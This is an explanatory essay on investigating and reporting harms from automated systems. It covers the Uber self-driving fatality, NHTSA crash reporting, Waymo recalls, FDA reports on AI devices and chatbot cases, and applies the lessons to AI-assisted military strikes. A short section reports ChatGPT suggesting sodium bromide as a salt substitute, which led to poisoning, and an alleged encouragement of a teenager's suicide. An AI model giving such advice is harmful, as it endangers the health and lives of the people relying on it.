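Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's sensor logs, video from inside and outside the car, phone records, interviews and tests at the scene.

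The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The car could have stopped in less than 150 feet, even within the software's limits on braking.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
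| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Misclassification was only part of the failure. Whenever the software changed the woman's label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could probably have detected that she was crossing, however it classified her.

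The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but did nothing for the first second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert during the pause. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

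The pause mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the software was tracking her but predicting the wrong path. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph with that limit, and to under 20 mph without it.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while it was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the NTSB agreed that switching the system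 off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

### The operator and the company

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to take over in an emergency. The camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in Herzberg's position from 637 feet away, so the road was not too dark to see her.

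Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later argued that she was reading work messages on a second phone while the programme played on the passenger seat, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The phone was outside the camera's view, so even this unusually complete record did not settle what she was looking at.

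Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Long periods of uneventful supervision encourage what the NTSB calls automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Uber had made complacency more likely in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Its self-driving division had no safety department. The division filmed its operators but seldom checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

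The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These are contributing causes in much the same sense as those in strikes.

The board doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019), which took the criminal case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. It reached this decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised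 probation. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB had found that her employer's safety culture helped create the conditions for her distraction.

### Reporting crashes before anyone knows the cause

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules for the 106 companies named in the order. They have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report.

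A company must report a crash if the driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system did anything wrong. An allegation is enough to start the reporting deadline, even if it comes from a newspaper. NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification because it would delay the reports, which the agency treats as an early warning. This is almost the reverse of the American military's procedure, in which staff can drop a claim of civilian harm if they can't match it to an operation.

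An early warning can lead to a correction fairly quickly. NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes. In some of them, cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August to update the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

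Crash reporting is incomplete partly because many driver-assistance systems record so little that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains. ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) criticises a 2025 amendment that ended the duty to report a driver-assistance crash only because a car needed towing. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields an outside investigator would want most: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened.

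### Waymo's recalls

The case of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, shows why reporting has to continue after a repair. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It suspended freeway rides while it changed the software and later resumed them. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

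Six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed two more recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other, which followed a collision, concerns police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the software update for it.

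Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations happened after the update. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Both NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. If the military updated the database entry for the school in Minab and announced a fix, nobody outside the military could check in this way whether the error had happened again.

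### What a known number of miles makes possible

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, and its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes may simply have driven much further. Waymo publishes its own mileage. The release notes for its data (Waymo, 2025) list downloadable files of miles by location and of crashes with their federal report identifiers, so that outsiders can recalculate the crash rates.

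By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, or roughly 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

Knowing the distance driven also helps show how reliable a figure is. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about three crashes where 58 would have been expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent, allowing for chance alone. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three in 270 million miles.

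An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two percentages measure different kinds of crash in different years, so they don't conflict. But the institute found that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, which the overall figure doesn't show. The data are also limited to cars that drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

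Waymo can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous fault in construction zones. An army that knew how many AI-supported strikes it had carried out could find a similar pattern, such as a system that works well against vehicles in open country but badly against buildings in towns.

### Why medical reports seldom establish cause

In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. Doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, but warns that they don't prove a device caused the harm and can't be used to calculate rates.

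A report may consist of a few sentences by someone who wasn't in the room. It often doesn't make clear whether the AI component was running, what it displayed, or whether the doctor followed it. Sick patients also get worse for other reasons, so the cause of an injury is harder to establish than when a car hits a pedestrian. No independent board routinely investigates afterwards. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues assessed the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, which may reflect differences in who reports more than differences in how dangerous the devices are.

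A Reuters investigation published in February 2026 described the best-known case, which involves the TruDi system. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Before its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Two of them had strokes after damage to a major artery, and patients have sued. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any of the injuries.

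The rise is a good reason to investigate, but the reports don't include the number of operations that used the system before and after the change. Hospitals could count these operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after the change, much of the increase would be expected.

### Harm from a chatbot's advice

General-purpose chatbots usually don't count as medical devices in the United States, so these reporting duties don't cover them. Cases involving chatbots become known through doctors and lawsuits.

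In August 2025, doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent about three weeks in hospital. When the doctors put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride, though it added that the context mattered. They never saw the man's conversation, so their test shows only that ChatGPT could have given him this advice.

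Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but they don't always settle whether it contributed to a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, found his long exchanges with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and a court has to decide what effect the messages had.

Researchers can measure dangerous medical advice without waiting for injuries. For the NOHARM benchmark, released in December 2025, specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had referred for advice. The team then tested 31 language models, whose recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The best models were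 still safer than the generalist doctors in the comparison.

The 22 per cent figure applies to the poorly performing models, and newer models have since replaced those tested. It is a rate of errors per output, not a rate of harm to patients, because no patient acted on the advice. A large share of the errors were omissions, which also matter in targeting because a summary can leave out a vital report even when every sentence in it is true.

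### Laws that stop at the military

NHTSA's order doesn't apply to government entities. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 days to report a death, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". An unlawful air strike would not fall under that exclusion, but a developer is unlikely to decide on its own that its customer's strike was unlawful.

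Besides military lobbying, these exemptions exist because a state can't regulate the federal government's wars and a vehicle regulator has no expertise in targeting. No other body has an equivalent duty, however, so the same language model may be subject to incident reporting in a civilian product but not in a targeting platform.

### What could carry over to strikes

Logs would be the easiest feature to copy. Uber recorded its cars' sensor data to improve its software, not to help the NTSB, and companies that build targeting systems need similar data. The 30-second rule would also transfer well. A military could require a report whenever civilians may have been harmed and AI had proposed, ranked or described the target at any stage. The reporting unit wouldn't have to decide whether the AI had contributed, which is the hardest question for it to answer in the first week.

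AI-assisted strikes would be harder to investigate independently than the Uber crash. The NTSB could visit the road, interview the operator and obtain Uber's data. After a strike, hostile forces often control the site and the attacker holds all the technical evidence. The American military has a partial model in the way the Air Force investigates serious aircraft accidents. The Air Force normally runs a confidential safety investigation, in which it can protect witnesses' statements so that people speak frankly, and a separate accident investigation whose report it can publish. A similar board for AI-assisted strikes would need staff with security clearances who didn't answer to the command that carried out the strike. Protection for witnesses couldn't extend to war crimes, so criminal investigators would need their own access to the logs.

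An independent inquiry is much less useful if the defence ministry controls the search for evidence. In the Netherlands, an independent commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager examined the bombing of Hawija and published its report in January 2025. Weeks later, the defence ministry found footage of the bombed area that the commission hadn't seen.

The strongest objection to publishing findings is the need for secrecy. If a report revealed that a model mistakes oxygen cylinders for rocket launchers, an enemy could use cylinders as decoys or learn which features to hide. Investigators could withhold the sensor, the threshold and the exact failure until the military had corrected it. They could still publish the date, the place, the number of dead, the general type of error and whether anyone had ignored a warning. In some cases, even those details could expose an intelligence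 source. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a count of all AI-supported strikes. American officials disclosed how many targets their forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, and it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning how many Maven had recommended.

Investigations need not slow strikes much, because logging can be automatic and the investigation comes afterwards. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours to prepare. At that rate, short reports on the 1,000 incidents of harm that Airwars tracked in the Iran war would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. A board could then choose a few dozen for full investigation, since a 20-month inquiry into every strike would be impossible. A more serious worry is that officers who know their decisions will be examined may hesitate when a rocket crew is about to fire. The rules could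 allow for that by judging urgent strikes on what was feasible at the time, as the law already does.

None of these features would guarantee a correction. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Arizona still had no process for approving tests of automated vehicles on safety grounds when the NTSB published its report. California could take Waymo off its freeways within a week because the company needed the state's permit. No outside regulator issues a permit for Maven, so the power to suspend it would have to come from the Pentagon or Congress.
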